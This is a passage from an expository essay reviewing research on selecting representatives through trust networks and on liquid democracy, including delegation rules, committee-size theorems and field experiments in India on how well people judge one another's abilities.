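$$\max_{|S|=k}\ \min_{v\in S}\ PR_{\,G-E^{+}(S)}(v)$$

Here *G* − *E*⁺(*S*) is the network without the links that lead out of *S*. In the chain of twelve, the rule picks persons 4, 8 and 12, who represent four people each. Choosing persons 10, 11 and 12 scores only 1, because person 12 has no supporters left.

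Whether this is an improvement depends on what a delegation means. If person 4 delegated to person 5 because 5 is the better judge, it is strange to seat 4 and leave out 5. In LiquidFeedback, though, a delegation is a fallback for when someone doesn't vote, and is much weaker evidence of who is the better judge. Grossi and colleagues have that system in mind, along with modest uses such as choosing a discussion panel or giving journalists an overview of opinion on a platform.

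The rule provably gives a separate community of people who trust one another its proportional share. If everyone names at most one delegate, software can find the best slate quickly. With several delegates per person, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve large cases in a reasonable time. The work is theoretical, and LiquidFeedback did not include the rule when the paper came out.

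### Matching citizens by opinion

The methods so far read support from the links alone. Hernández, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018), in *A networked voting rule for democratic representation*, combine the links with what people think. Their rule has five steps:

1. Citizens use an online platform to declare a "confidence circle" of people they trust.
2. They answer a list of yes-or-no questions, and can skip any of them.
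3. Software compares each citizen with every member of their circle and makes the closest match that citizen's representative. If there is a tie, the person with more connections wins.
4. Votes flow from each citizen to their representative, then to the representative's own representative, and so on until they reach a cycle. Only people in a cycle can get a seat.
5. Everyone in a cycle with more votes than a threshold joins the committee, and their vote there counts for the number of votes they collected.

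The closeness of citizens *j* and *k* is

$$\text{overlap}(j,k)=\frac{\text{questions that } j \text{ and } k \text{ answered the same way}}{\text{questions that both answered}}$$

Every chain ends in a cycle because everybody has exactly one representative. Overlap is the same in both directions, so each step along a chain leads to a match at least as close as the last one. Apart from ties, the cycles are therefore pairs of people who are each other's best match. Suppose Ana and Ben are such a pair, three people's votes reach Ana, and one person's vote reaches Ben. Votes do not travel around a cycle, so Ana has four votes and Ben has two, counting their own. With a threshold of three, Ana gets a seat and Ben doesn't, and the rule doesn't pass Ben's two votes on to her.

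The threshold therefore sets the committee's size only indirectly, so a designer who wants exactly 100 members has to adjust it until 100 people qualify. The overlap formula also favors people who answer few questions, because someone who answers only one agrees perfectly with everybody who gave the same answer.

Hernández and colleagues measure representativeness as the share of questions on which the committee's decision matches the result of a vote by the whole population. A committee that ignored the public would score about 0.5. In the main simulations, 10,000 citizens had about 40 contacts each and were asked 40 questions. Each citizen skipped a question with probability one third, and otherwise answered yes or no with odds that varied by question.

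The committee needed 29 members to reach a score of 0.9 in a population of 1,000, but only 15 in a population of 30,000. It had to be four times as large to halve the remaining error. An ordinary election from a closed list of randomly chosen candidates needed more than twice as many members for the same score. The rule did slightly better than an idealised election in which every citizen knew everyone else's opinions. The type of network made little difference, except that a few extremely well-connected people made the results slightly worse.

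The simulations lack a comparison with a random draw. Under the same assumptions about opinions, 29 randomly chosen people with equal votes would score about 0.90 in a population of any size, and 15 would score about 0.87. Many of the simulated questions had lopsided answers, so any reasonable sample would do well on them. The rule therefore did no better than a random draw with 1,000 citizens, but with 30,000 it needed a committee only roughly half as large for the same score. This gain probably arises because people who side with the majority on many questions match more of their contacts and therefore collect more votes.

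A more serious problem is that the simulation tested the committee on the same questions that the software had used to match people. A platform that already has everyone's answers to those questions can count them and doesn't need a committee. The committee would be useful for new questions, but in the simulation a citizen's answers to different questions were independent, so a close match on the first 40 would not help predict the answer to the 41st. Real opinions are correlated to some extent, and the rule's value depends on how strongly.

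In this system, software chooses each citizen's representative from the circle the citizen has picked. The follow-up, *Analyzing a networked social algorithm for collective selection of representative committees* by Hernández, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2019), gives citizens more influence over this choice. They rate the integrity of each person in their circle from 0 to 1, and the software multiplies the overlap by this rating before it picks the best match. A citizen can rule someone out with a rating of 0, however similar their opinions.

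In the simulations, everyone had a true level of integrity, spread evenly from 0 to 1, which others perceived with some random error. With a typical error of 0.22, the average integrity of the committee was about 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the population. But the committee now had to be larger to reach a representativeness score of 0.9, with 78 members for 2,500 citizens and 36 for 40,000. A random draw would need only 29 members, but it would not tend to select people with more integrity.

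Hernández and colleagues also ran the rule on two real friendship networks, one of about 55,000 Croatian users of the music service Deezer and one of about 3 million users of Orkut, a former social network. The results were similar, but the researchers had to invent the users' opinions and integrity. They then made some citizens rate dishonest people highly and honest people poorly. The committee's integrity held up when 20% did this and collapsed at around 40%. Having 80% of the population refuse to serve made almost no difference.

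The weak point is the assumption that integrity is a single number and that people make independent mistakes in judging it. Party supporters tend to trust their own politicians and distrust the others, so supporters of the same party would make similar mistakes. The simulations didn't include such errors.

### People whose answers predict other people's

Researchers can also use a network to choose whom to ask. In *Modeling Spread of Preferences in Social Networks for Sampling-based Preference Aggregation*, Dhamal, Vallam and Narahari (2017) looked for a small group whose combined ranking of some options comes close to the ranking of the whole population. Unlike the other researchers, they started with real people's preferences. They built a Facebook app in which users ranked five options on each of eight topics, and recorded the friendships among 844 users.

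Four of the topics were personal, such as lifestyle and favourite chat app. The other four, which the researchers call social, included priorities for government investment, the choice of a political leader and favourite websites. The researchers measured disagreement between two users as the share of option pairs that the users ranked in opposite order. Two random rankings differ on half of the pairs on average. The app's users differed on 40% of pairs for personal topics and 30% for social ones.

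Eight topics are too few to test a selection method, so the researchers generated 10,000 more. For each one, they gave one person a random ranking and then moved outwards through the network, giving each new person a ranking that differed from a friend's by an amount typical of that pair. Preferences in the generated data are therefore related to friendships in roughly the same way as in the app's data.

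The selection method that worked best in practice adds one representative at a time, always picking the person who most increases the total similarity between citizens and their closest representative. Each representative's ranking then counts once for every person they represent. A cautious version instead tries to improve the match of the worst-matched citizen. Dhamal and colleagues show that both versions achieve at least 63% of the best possible similarity score.

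The network methods clearly beat random polling when the group was small, where polling was also erratic. But choosing the people with the most and closest friends did nearly as well as the more elaborate methods. On the social topics, a random poll of reasonable size was good enough. The researchers suggest that news and other shared sources make people's views on these topics alike, whether or not they are friends. They report the difference between personal and social topics with low confidence because it rests on four topics of each kind.

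If the difference is real, it weakens the case for using friendship networks in national politics, where the social topics are the ones that matter. The test also favored the methods, because the computer had created the 10,000 topics by spreading preferences along the same links that the methods then used.

### Questions that nobody has foreseen

A parliament spends much of its time on issues that nobody had in mind when it was chosen. Meir and colleagues study this case. Citizens pick a committee from among themselves, and the committee then votes on a long series of yes-or-no issues. The organisers may know how often each pair of citizens disagrees, which they could estimate from a sample of issues, but not what each citizen will want on future issues. They can use this knowledge to choose the members, to weight their votes, or both.

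The main theorem is that no rule the organisers adopt has a better worst case, across all possible populations, than choosing a committee of the same size at random and giving each member one vote.

The proof constructs a population in which every two citizens disagree on exactly the same number of issues. No citizen is more central than any other, so a rule that treats citizens alike can only pick at random. The proof then reverses every citizen's answer on every issue. This leaves the disagreements between pairs unchanged, so the organisers can't tell the two populations apart. Any voting rule inside the committee that favours one side in the first population does worse in the second, and a simple majority does best over the two together.

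The result is strong but concerns an extreme case, because the construction needs *n*! issues for *n* citizens, or 3,628,800 issues for ten people. Real opinions come in clusters, and a method that finds the clusters could beat the lottery in practice, as weighting the members does when there are only a few issues. The theorem also covers only rules whose only information about citizens is how often they disagree. It applies to networks built from similarity of opinion. Links that people declare because they trust someone's judgement could carry other information, but supporters of such networks would have to show this.

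Meir and colleagues also work out how large a random committee should be when the value of each member's time is taken into account. The best size grows with the population to the power of two thirds, so a country with eight times as many people should have a committee four times as large. Each mistake affects more people in a larger country, so it is worth using more members' time to avoid one, even though a larger country doesn't need a larger sample for the same accuracy.

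Drawing lots is the only method described here that has been used to choose assemblies of real citizens. Meir and colleagues cite the assemblies that preceded the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion in Ireland, and a permanent assembly in the German-speaking community of Belgium. Among the network methods, users of the Facebook app gave real rankings but did not elect anyone, and the tests of MesRank and the Hernández rule used existing links or invented opinions. MaxMinAbsorb has so far been supported only by proofs.

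## Finding people who know the subject

A council that mirrors the population will know about as much as the population does. For a question about drug licensing, a designer may want people who know more, and a trust network might help to find them. A single trust score per person works poorly for this, because people trust each other for particular things. *Diversity and Expertise in Representative Governance* (Revel, 2023) reports a survey in which 117 people at an MIT research institute could answer or delegate each of 11 questions about how to run the institute. Those who delegated tended to pick different people for different questions.

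### Links labelled by subject

Rodriguez's 2006 paper *Social Decision Making with Multi-Relational Networks and Grammar-Based Particle Swarms* extended dynamically distributed democracy to take account of subjects. Each citizen keeps a personal list of subjects and attaches trust links to them. For example, Ana might link "schools" to Ben and "health care" to Cara. Citizens can also mark two of their subjects as related, and they tag each question with its subjects.

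When a vote comes up, software sends out walkers from every citizen, each with an energy of 1. A walker may follow only links that are relevant to the question, according to a set of rules that Rodriguez calls a grammar:

1. If the citizen has voted, the walker goes to the option they chose and stops.
2. Otherwise the walker enters one of the citizen's subjects. If the citizen tagged the question as 60% schools and 40% health care, it enters "schools" with a probability of 60%. For citizens who haven't tagged the question, the software uses tags that it works out from everyone else's.
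3. From the subject, the walker follows a trust link to another person and returns to rule 1.
4. If the subject has no trust links, the walker tries a related subject. If there is none, it stops and the vote is lost.

The option that collects the most energy wins. A walker loses a share δ of its energy at each step, which has the same effect as a damping factor of 1 − δ. Rodriguez reasons that the further a walker travels, the less its destination reflects what the citizen wanted. Subjects count as stops, so a direct vote takes one step and a delegated vote takes at least three. A detour through a related subject adds one more. With δ = 0.1, a three-step delegated vote counts for 81% of a direct one, or 73% with a detour.

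Suppose the question is whether schools should give flu vaccinations during lessons. Ben, a teacher, and Cara, a nurse, vote for different options, while Ana, Dan and Eve stay away. Ana and Dan trust Ben on schools and Cara on health care. Eve trusts Cara on health care and nobody on schools, but has marked the two subjects as related. Ignoring the loss of energy, the weights are:

| How citizens tag the question | Ben's weight | Cara's weight |
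|---|---|---|
| Schools only | 3 | 2 |
| 60% schools, 40% health care | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Health care only | 1 | 4 |
| No labels, all links pooled | 2 | 3 |

With pooled links, Cara wins every question, even those purely about schools. With labels, the winner depends on how citizens tag the question. Ben wins only if it counts as more than 75% about schools, so Cara can still win a question tagged as mostly about schools.

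Using related subjects saves citizens from filling in links for everything, but it involves some guesswork. For example, Eve never said that she trusted Cara on schools. The design also loses information about how closely subjects are related. Citizens can give a strength to each "related" link, but the software scales the strengths of the available links so that they add up to 1. If a subject has only one such link, a strength of 0.1 has the same effect as 0.9. A designer could fix this by multiplying the walker's energy by the strength of the link.

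### Competence, popularity and agreement

A link's label gives its subject but not the citizen's reason for making it. Rodriguez defines the strength of trust as the probability that the other person is "good", given what the citizen knows about them, and lets each citizen decide what "good" means. One citizen may link to a person who shares their values and another to a person who knows more than they do, and the software adds the two links together.

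A high score on health care can therefore reflect popularity as well as competence. Suppose 1,000 people know of a television doctor and 50 of them (5%) link to the doctor. Only 40 people know of a specialist, but 30 of them (75%) link to the specialist. The television doctor still gets the higher score, because it counts links and not the share of people who link among those who could have an opinion.

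People may also score highly because others agree with them. If 70 out of 100 citizens believe something false about a vaccine, and each citizen links to one person who shares their view, people who hold the false belief receive 70 of the 100 links. That would be fair representation on a question of values, but when a question has a correct answer, the network repeats the majority's mistake and gives it more authority.

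Rodriguez suggests that PageRank-style scoring, in which support from well-supported people counts for more, may measure expertise better than a simple count of links. Such scoring would help if people who know a subject are also better at recognising others who do. But the simulations Rodriguez cites for the method tested questions of values, so they are no evidence that it finds experts.

### Whether acquaintances can recognise ability

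The best evidence that people can identify ability in others comes from very small businesses in Amravati, an Indian city of about 550,000 people. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested whether owners could tell which of their neighbours would make good use of extra money. They put 1,345 owners, mostly tailors, food sellers, hairdressers and shopkeepers, into groups of about five neighbours. Each owner judged how much a $100 grant would raise the profits of each person in the group. The researchers then gave the grant to a third of the owners, chosen by lottery, and tracked everyone's earnings.

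The lottery makes this a good test because, without it, neighbours could have looked well informed by naming the people who already earned the most. Comparing winners and losers whom neighbours had rated alike shows how much difference the money made.

On average, the grant raised monthly earnings by 9.4% of its value. For owners whom their neighbours placed in the top third, the gain was 24% to 30%, while the other two thirds showed no clear gain. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error that did not change the conclusions.

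Neighbours also knew things that a survey could not easily pick up. A statistical model based on age, education, assets and similar facts predicted returns about as well as the neighbours did, but adding the neighbours' opinions improved it. In one comparison, the owners ranked in the top third by the model had a monthly return of 13.6% when the model left out those opinions and 38% when it included them.

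The design avoids the problem of the television doctor because about the same number of people judged every owner, so being widely known brought no advantage. Neighbours fully agreed about someone in fewer than 15% of cases, and Hussam and colleagues found that each additional opinion, up to the four available, improved the predictions. They also asked each group which of its members would give the most accurate answers. The people named were about 40% more accurate than the others, which is modest support for the idea behind PageRank-style scoring, though the difference could be due to chance.

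All these predictions came from people with nothing to gain by lying. The researchers also gave some people a reason to lie, by telling half of the groups that whoever they ranked highest would get extra tickets in the lottery for the grant. For practical reasons, this part of the experiment used rankings of income, assets and profits instead of predicted returns. The incentive made the rankings 30% to 34% less accurate, and people favoured their relatives and close friends. Small payments for truthful answers largely reversed these effects.

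The prize was tiny, since each ranking earned the top person only one ticket beyond the 20 everyone had, although participants didn't know the number in advance. A seat on a body that licenses drugs would be worth far more, both to the candidates and to the companies that depend on its decisions. The loss of a third of the accuracy is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to a typical figure for national politics.

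### Asking villagers who spreads news well

People can also name others who are good at spreading information. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested this in two large experiments in India, reported in *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019). In each of 213 villages in Karnataka, they told three or five households about a free phone-in with a guaranteed prize, then counted the calls. They picked the households at random in a third of the villages, chose respected village elders in another third, and in the rest chose people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news.

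| Who heard first | Average calls per village |
|---|---|
| Random households | 8.1 |
| Village elders | 6.9 |
| People named as good at spreading news | 11.7 |

The other experiment, in 521 villages in the state of Haryana, dealt with a more important matter, the vaccination of children. Researchers recruited six people per village to remind others about monthly vaccination camps. About 18 children per camp received at least one vaccine in villages where the researchers chose these people at random, compared with 23 where villagers nominated them as good at spreading news. That is an increase of 27%, though the paper's abstract puts it at 22%.

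In some of the Haryana villages, Banerjee and colleagues instead asked whom people there trusted. The people named did somewhat better than random households and somewhat worse than the news-spreaders, but neither difference was statistically significant. Together with the poor result for elders, this suggests that when designers want people with a specific ability, it is safer to ask about that ability than about general trust or respect.

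It is surprising that villagers can do this at all, since most people know little about who talks to whom beyond their own circle. Banerjee and colleagues offer an explanation based on a measure called diffusion centrality:

$$DC=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(q\,g)^{t}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here *g* is a table of who talks to whom, *q* is the probability that a person passes on a piece of news to a given contact in one period, and *T* is the number of periods before people lose interest. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up each row. A person's score is the expected number of times that others hear a piece of news that started with that person. The researchers prove that villagers can eventually rank everyone correctly without knowing *g*, just by counting how often they hear news that started with each person.

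This explanation also suggests why the result may not extend to finding experts. Counting how often a name comes up works here because being heard about is nearly the same as being able to spread news. In a national debate on health policy, people using the same method would name the most familiar commentator, who may not know the most about the subject.

In an earlier version of the paper, Banerjee and colleagues point out that the ability to name central people in villages of about a thousand may not extend to networks of hundreds of thousands or millions. The owners in Amravati knew one another even better than the villagers did. On average, they reported visiting another member of their group 22 times in the previous month, and they could see how busy a neighbour's shop was. By contrast, few citizens have watched a health economist at work, and a policy's effects can take years to appear.

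The method should therefore transfer best to people who work side by side. Nurses could rate the doctors on their wards, engineers could rate the colleagues whose designs they check, and a national system could combine many such local judgements. Designers of such a system may also be able to create this kind of contact where it is missing. The International Growth Centre's *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information to improve targeting* (2026) reports early evidence from Ghana that networking among business owners gives them useful information about one another. None of these experiments tested whether people can judge who understands public policy, so applying their results to national decisions is an extrapolation.

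### How many experts to seat

Even if a network identified the most competent people perfectly, the organisers would still have to decide how many of them to seat. *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* (Revel, Lin and Halpern, 2021) studies this question under assumptions that favour a small body. It keeps the set-up of the jury theorem but lets competence vary from person to person. The organisers know everyone's competence, seat the top *k* people, and give each of them one vote. Even then, the best size is a constant share of the population rather than a handful of excellent judges.

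To see why, consider what happens when two people join a body with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if the existing majority rests on a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. They do good if the right answer was one vote short and both are right. They do harm if the right answer was ahead by one and both are wrong. If all existing members have competence *H* and both newcomers have competence *c*, adding them improves the body's accuracy when

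$$\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^2>\frac{H}{1-H}$$

If members are right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so the newcomers help if *c* is above 75%. Three such members reach the right decision 97.2% of the time. Adding two people who are right 80% of the time raises this to 98.0%, while adding two who are right 70% of the time lowers it to 96.3%.

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the body. Newcomers who are right 80% of the time improve both a body of three and a body of 10,001, though they improve the larger one by much less. Adding people therefore keeps helping until everyone above the threshold is included, and those people make up a fixed share of the population. If competence is spread evenly between 10% and 90%, the best size is at least about 19% of the population.

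Revel and colleagues also prove a result for the case where competence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that the best experts in a large country are almost never wrong. Even then, the best size for a congress is between 17% and 50% of the population. Their simulations suggest about 25%, which would have been 73 million people in the United States in 2004.

Real parliaments are nowhere near this. Using data on 240 legislatures, Revel and colleagues estimate that the number of members grows roughly with the population to the power of 0.36, so a country with eight times as many people has only about twice as many members. This is close to the "cube-root law" that the political scientist Rein Taagepera proposed in 1972, based on how much time members spend talking to constituents and to each other. The law featured in the debate over Italy's 2020 referendum, which cut parliament from 945 members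 to 600. Later work found a flaw in his derivation and concluded that the same reasoning leads to a square root.

The theorem identifies the most accurate size but doesn't measure how much accuracy a smaller body loses. The loss can be tiny, so parliaments aren't necessarily making many more mistakes than they need to. In a population of 1,000 with competence spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best single person is wrong about once in 1,000 decisions, and a majority of the best three is wrong about once in 91,000. Adding another 247 experts would reduce an error that is already negligible. Revel and colleagues suggest studying which sizes come close to the maximum accuracy, which is a more useful question for a real parliament.

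The best size for a representative body also depends on the cost of its members. Revel and colleagues describe a related model by Malik Magdon-Ismail and Lirong Xia, in which citizens form equal groups and each group sends its best member. In this model too, the best size is proportional to the population if members cost nothing. If members have a cost, the best size grows only with the logarithm of the population, much more slowly than even real parliaments do.

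Whether a small body of experts would do better than a vote by everyone depends on how often the average citizen is right. If the average citizen is right less than half of the time, any group of people who are right more than half of the time will do better than a large electorate. If the average citizen is right clearly more than half of the time, the electorate and a parliament-sized group of experts are both almost certain to be right. When the average citizen is right barely more than half of the time, a small body can still do better if its members are competent enough.

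These near-certainties depend on experts making mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they trained at the same universities. Shared mistakes weaken the case for a huge body and also make a small one much less reliable than the formulas imply.

The other doubtful assumption is that the organisers can identify the best people. Revel calls this a mathematical abstraction that is neither realistic nor defensible in an actual democracy. Revel and colleagues argue that a less reliable selection method would require an even larger body. But extra seats help only if they go to people above the threshold. If organisers mistake popularity in a network for competence and add two well-known people who are right 70% of the time to a panel whose members are right 90% of the time, the panel becomes less accurate.

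## When delegation should help in theory

In liquid democracy, voters decide for themselves whether to hand their vote to someone who knows more, rather than having an organiser seat the experts. The group doesn't always do better, even if everybody delegates only to better-informed people, because delegation raises the average competence behind each vote but also leaves fewer people making independent judgements.

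### The standard model

Most later work uses the model from *Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2018). The set-up is the same as in the jury theorem, except that competence varies from voter to voter. A voter's neighbours are the people they have links to. Voters may delegate only to neighbours they "approve" of, meaning those whose competence exceeds their own by more than a margin α. Competence therefore rises at every step of a delegation chain, so cycles can't occur. The casting voters vote with the weight they have collected, and the weighted majority decides.

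A delegation rule sets the probability that a voter delegates to each approved neighbour. Its gain on a given network is

$$\text{gain}=P(\text{correct with delegation})-P(\text{correct with direct voting})$$

Kahng and colleagues want a delegation rule to have positive gain and to do no harm. A rule has positive gain if, for every large enough number of voters, the gain exceeds some fixed amount on at least one network. It does no harm if its worst loss on any network shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows. The second condition is much more demanding because it covers every possible network, including ones that may never occur in practice.

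Positive gain is easy to achieve. Suppose voters come in pairs, one right 30% of the time and the other 70%. Direct voting is no better than a coin toss. If the weaker member of each pair delegates to the stronger, 11 pairs reach the right decision 92% of the time, and their accuracy approaches 100% as the number of pairs grows.

The other condition fails on a star network. The person at the centre is right 4/5 of the time. Everybody else is a "leaf", who is right 2/3 of the time and is linked only to the centre. If every leaf delegates, the centre decides alone.

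| Voters | Direct voting is right | Right if all leaves delegate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.0% | 80% | 0 |
| 5 | 83.0% | 80% | −3.0 points |
| 11 | 89.6% | 80% | −9.6 points |
| 101 | 99.98% | 80% | −20.0 points |

Each leaf has made a sensible choice by replacing a vote that is right 67% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time, but the group suffers when too many leaves do this. In a large star, the remaining leaves can outvote a mistaken centre as long as fewer than a quarter of the leaves delegate, because two thirds of the other three quarters is half of all votes. If more than a quarter delegate, the group is right only when the centre is, and a leaf can't tell whether that many have delegated.

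### Why no local rule is safe

Kahng and colleagues call a rule local if a voter's choice depends only on who their neighbours are and which of them they approve of. Delegating to a random approved neighbour is local, but delegating only to a neighbour who will vote in person is not, because it depends on what the neighbour does. Their main theorem is that no local rule both has positive gain and does no harm.

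The proof starts from the fact that a rule with positive gain must make some voter delegate in some situation. If, for example, it does so when a voter approves of exactly two neighbours, one can build a network in which a large number of voters all approve of the same two neighbours and no others.

For example, suppose a million people vote. Of these, 100,000 are each right 40% of the time, and all approve of the same two people, who are each right 80% of the time. The other 900,000 or so have no links and are each right 52% of the time. Under direct voting, about 508,000 votes are correct, give or take a thousand, so the majority is almost certain to be right. If the 100,000 delegate, half to each of the two, both delegates are wrong 4% of the time, and then only about 468,000 votes are correct and the majority is wrong. Delegation therefore raises the expected number of correct votes to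 548,000 but makes the decision less reliable.

With *k* shared delegates of competence *p*, the loss in the proof approaches (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the chance that all of them are wrong. For ten delegates who are each right 80% of the time, that is about one in ten million. The loss is larger with weaker delegates. Suppose ten people who are right half of the time share the votes of people who are right 30% of the time, in an electorate where direct voting is reliably right but only by a narrow margin. The group then fails whenever fewer than three of the ten are right, which happens about 5% of the time. So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the network.

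In the longer journal version, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) point out that the theorem holds even if voters can rank their approved neighbours by competence, because each voter's approved neighbours are equally competent in the networks used in the proof.

### Capping the votes a delegate can hold

A central authority that sees the whole network can avoid the problem. Kahng and colleagues propose a procedure called GreedyCap, which finds the person whom the most voters approve of and assigns them those voters' ballots, up to a cap. It then sets aside that person and the voters whose ballots were assigned, and repeats the process with everyone left. Voters who didn't fit under the cap either have their ballots assigned to another neighbour they approve of or cast their own, and no ballot is passed on more than once.

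GreedyCap has positive gain and does no harm, provided that nobody's competence comes arbitrarily close to 0 or 100%. The proof needs this condition because, without it, delegation can do harm even with a cap of two votes. Suppose that among 101 voters, 50 are always right and 49 are always wrong. The other two are right 1/3 and 2/3 of the time, and the weaker approves of the stronger. Under direct voting, the majority is right if at least one of these two is right, which happens 7/9 of the time. If the weaker delegates to the stronger, the majority is right only 2/3 of the time.

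The theorem's cap on how many votes one person can hold must grow with the number of voters *n*, but more slowly than the square root of log *n*, which is about 4.4 for 293 million people. This condition on growth doesn't fix the cap for any particular country, but it shows how conservative the proof is, since a national system that limited each person to a handful of votes would hardly be liquid democracy.

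### A harsher critique and a reply

Caragiannis and Micha (2019) add three negative results in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*. In some cases, natural local delegation rules do much worse than both direct voting and giving every vote to one person. Delegating to less informed people can greatly improve a decision. Finding the best pattern of delegations is computationally hard, even when everyone's competence is known.

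An example shows how the second, counterintuitive result can occur. Among 1,001 voters, 500 are always wrong and have no links. The other 501 form a star whose leaves are right 99% of the time and whose centre is right 98% of the time. A correct majority needs all 501 of them, so direct voting succeeds less than 1% of the time. If the leaves delegate to the slightly less competent centre, the group is right 98% of the time. Delegation helps here because it makes the 501 voters right or wrong together.

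Caragiannis and Micha also dispute the assumption that people delegate to voters more competent than themselves. A voter who is right 10% of the time on some question is in effect 90% confident of the wrong answer, so someone who is usually right looks badly misinformed to that voter. In Caragiannis and Micha's version of the model, voters who are right less than half the time delegate to people who are wrong even more often.

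Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, answer each point. They argue that most people choose a standing delegate in advance, based on trust and reputation, and so have no hunch about the question that a delegate could confirm. Extrapolating from Germany's Pirate Party, they expect delegated votes to make up about 90% of the total in a mature system. They regard the awkward networks as rare fragments of a much larger network, and think limits on voting weight would make them harmless. They also see no need to find the best pattern of delegations if an ordinary one gives the right answer.

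The last point is convincing, since no voting system finds the best possible arrangement. The argument about trust is weaker. The 90% is a guess, because Butterworth and Booth know of no large, stable system to measure. They also expect voters to learn over time which delegates were wrong, but for many policies it never becomes clear who was right. Their appeal to the jury theorem supports direct voting just as well. If a large electorate with average competence above one half is certain to be right, it will be right without delegation, which can then only save people effort.

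### Delegating at random

The theorem of Kahng and colleagues concerns the worst network, while Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025) study the typical case in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*. They draw each voter's competence from a distribution and let voters delegate at random, with probabilities that depend on competence. They require positive gain and no harm only with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows, rather than on every network.

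Two conditions are enough to ensure that delegation does no harm in this sense. The average competence behind the votes must rise by a fixed amount, and the largest number of votes that anyone holds must become a vanishing share of the total. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows why the share matters. If *n* is the number of votes, *w* the largest voting weight and δ the amount by which the weighted average competence exceeds one half, then

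$$P(\text{wrong})\le e^{-2\delta^2 n/w}$$

If average accuracy is 55% and nobody holds more than a thousandth of the votes, the group is wrong less than 0.7% of the time. In a country of 293 million, this limit would let a delegate hold 293,000 votes. It is much higher than the cap in GreedyCap, which also has to work for groups whose average accuracy is barely different from one half. If someone may hold a hundredth of the votes, the bound on the error rate rises to 61%, which guarantees almost nothing.

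Berinsky and colleagues prove that three models of behaviour meet the conditions, as long as competence varies continuously.

| Model | Who delegates | To whom | Most votes held by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Everyone with the same probability | A random person among the more competent | At most *n* to some power below 1 |
| Confidence-based | Less competent people more often | Anyone, at random | At most a multiple of log *n* |
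| General continuous | Everyone with the same probability | Anyone, but more competent people more often | At most a multiple of log *n* |

We can think of the upward model as adding voters one at a time, starting with the most competent. Each newcomer either votes, which starts a new group, or delegates to a random earlier voter and joins that person's group. Large groups attract more newcomers, but new groups keep appearing, so no group's share stays large forever.

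The theorem's proof includes a formula for the expected size of a group, which gives the number of votes that the most competent person can expect. With 293 million voters, that person can expect about 19,000 votes if half of the voters delegate. If 90% delegate, the share that Butterworth and Booth expect, the number is about 43 million, or 15% of all votes. The theorem still holds in that case, but no country is large enough to benefit much from it.

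The confidence-based model is more surprising because nobody needs to know who is competent. It is enough that less competent voters are more likely to delegate. Suppose half of the voters are right 30% of the time and have an 80% chance of delegating, while the other half are right 60% of the time and have a 20% chance of delegating. Average competence is 45%, so a large group voting directly is almost always wrong. With delegation, four out of five people who still cast a vote come from the more competent half. This raises the average competence behind each vote to 54%, so a large group is almost always right.

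Votes stay spread out in this model because voters receive fewer than one direct delegation each on average. Chains of delegation then die out, as families do when parents have fewer than one child on average. The same argument applies to the general continuous model, where voters may delegate to someone less competent than themselves but are more likely to pick someone better. Berinsky and colleagues found this model consistent with people's behavior in their small experiments.

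All three models let a voter delegate to anybody, so no social network limits the choice. Berinsky and colleagues argue that people have often heard of experts they don't know personally. They can extend the results to a network only if each voter's neighbours are a random sample of the population, which isn't the case in a star network.

The assumption that fame doesn't attract delegations matters just as much. In the general continuous model, a voter's chance of being chosen as a delegate depends only on competence, and the highest chance is only a limited number of times the lowest. Someone ten times as likely to be chosen as the average voter would receive about ten direct delegations at most. A television doctor known to 50 million people could receive millions, which the model doesn't allow for.

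### Which networks are safe

Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?*, return to social networks and ask which structures make local delegation rules safe. In the simplest rules they study, a voter with enough approved neighbours delegates to one of them at random, and any other voter votes directly.

Such rules do no harm on complete networks, where everyone is linked to everyone else, or on random regular networks, where everyone has the same number of randomly chosen neighbours. On both, delegation also brings a definite gain whenever enough people delegate and average competence is just below one half. Chatterjee and colleagues prove similar results for networks in which nobody has very many links, and for networks in which everybody has a fairly large number, if voters delegate only when they approve of at least two thirds of their neighbours.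 On these last two types, doing no harm again requires that nobody's competence is too close to 0 or 100%.

With the same limit on competence, they also prove that a small amount of delegation is harmless on any network. If the number of delegated votes grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, their effect becomes negligible compared with the random variation in an ordinary vote. For 293 million voters the square root is about 17,000, so the result covers very little of the delegation that liquid democracy is meant to allow.

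The condition for networks with few links per person is also stricter than it sounds. If voters approve only of people at least 10 percentage points more competent than themselves, a chain can have up to ten steps. If everyone has at most *d* links, the votes reaching one person can multiply by *d* at each step, to roughly *d*¹⁰. The theorem requires this number to stay below the square root of *n*, so 293 million people could have only two links each. With a margin of 50 points, they could have about 130 links each, but few people know anyone that much more competent. Real chains overlap and seldom reach their maximum length, so networks with more links may well be safe, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

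*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), a review of work on delegation and accuracy, describes results in which groups became less accurate as people had more links, because fewer people cast votes themselves. One likely reason for the drop in voters is that people who can see more of the network find the same few experts.

Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that liquid democracy works best in networks where the number of links does not vary greatly from person to person. This is a problem for a national trust network, because many real social networks are very unequal. They leave it to future work to test whether real networks, or the standard models of them, meet their conditions. Until that is tested, the positive theorems apply mainly to networks that look unlike the ones a country would have.

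### What the model leaves out

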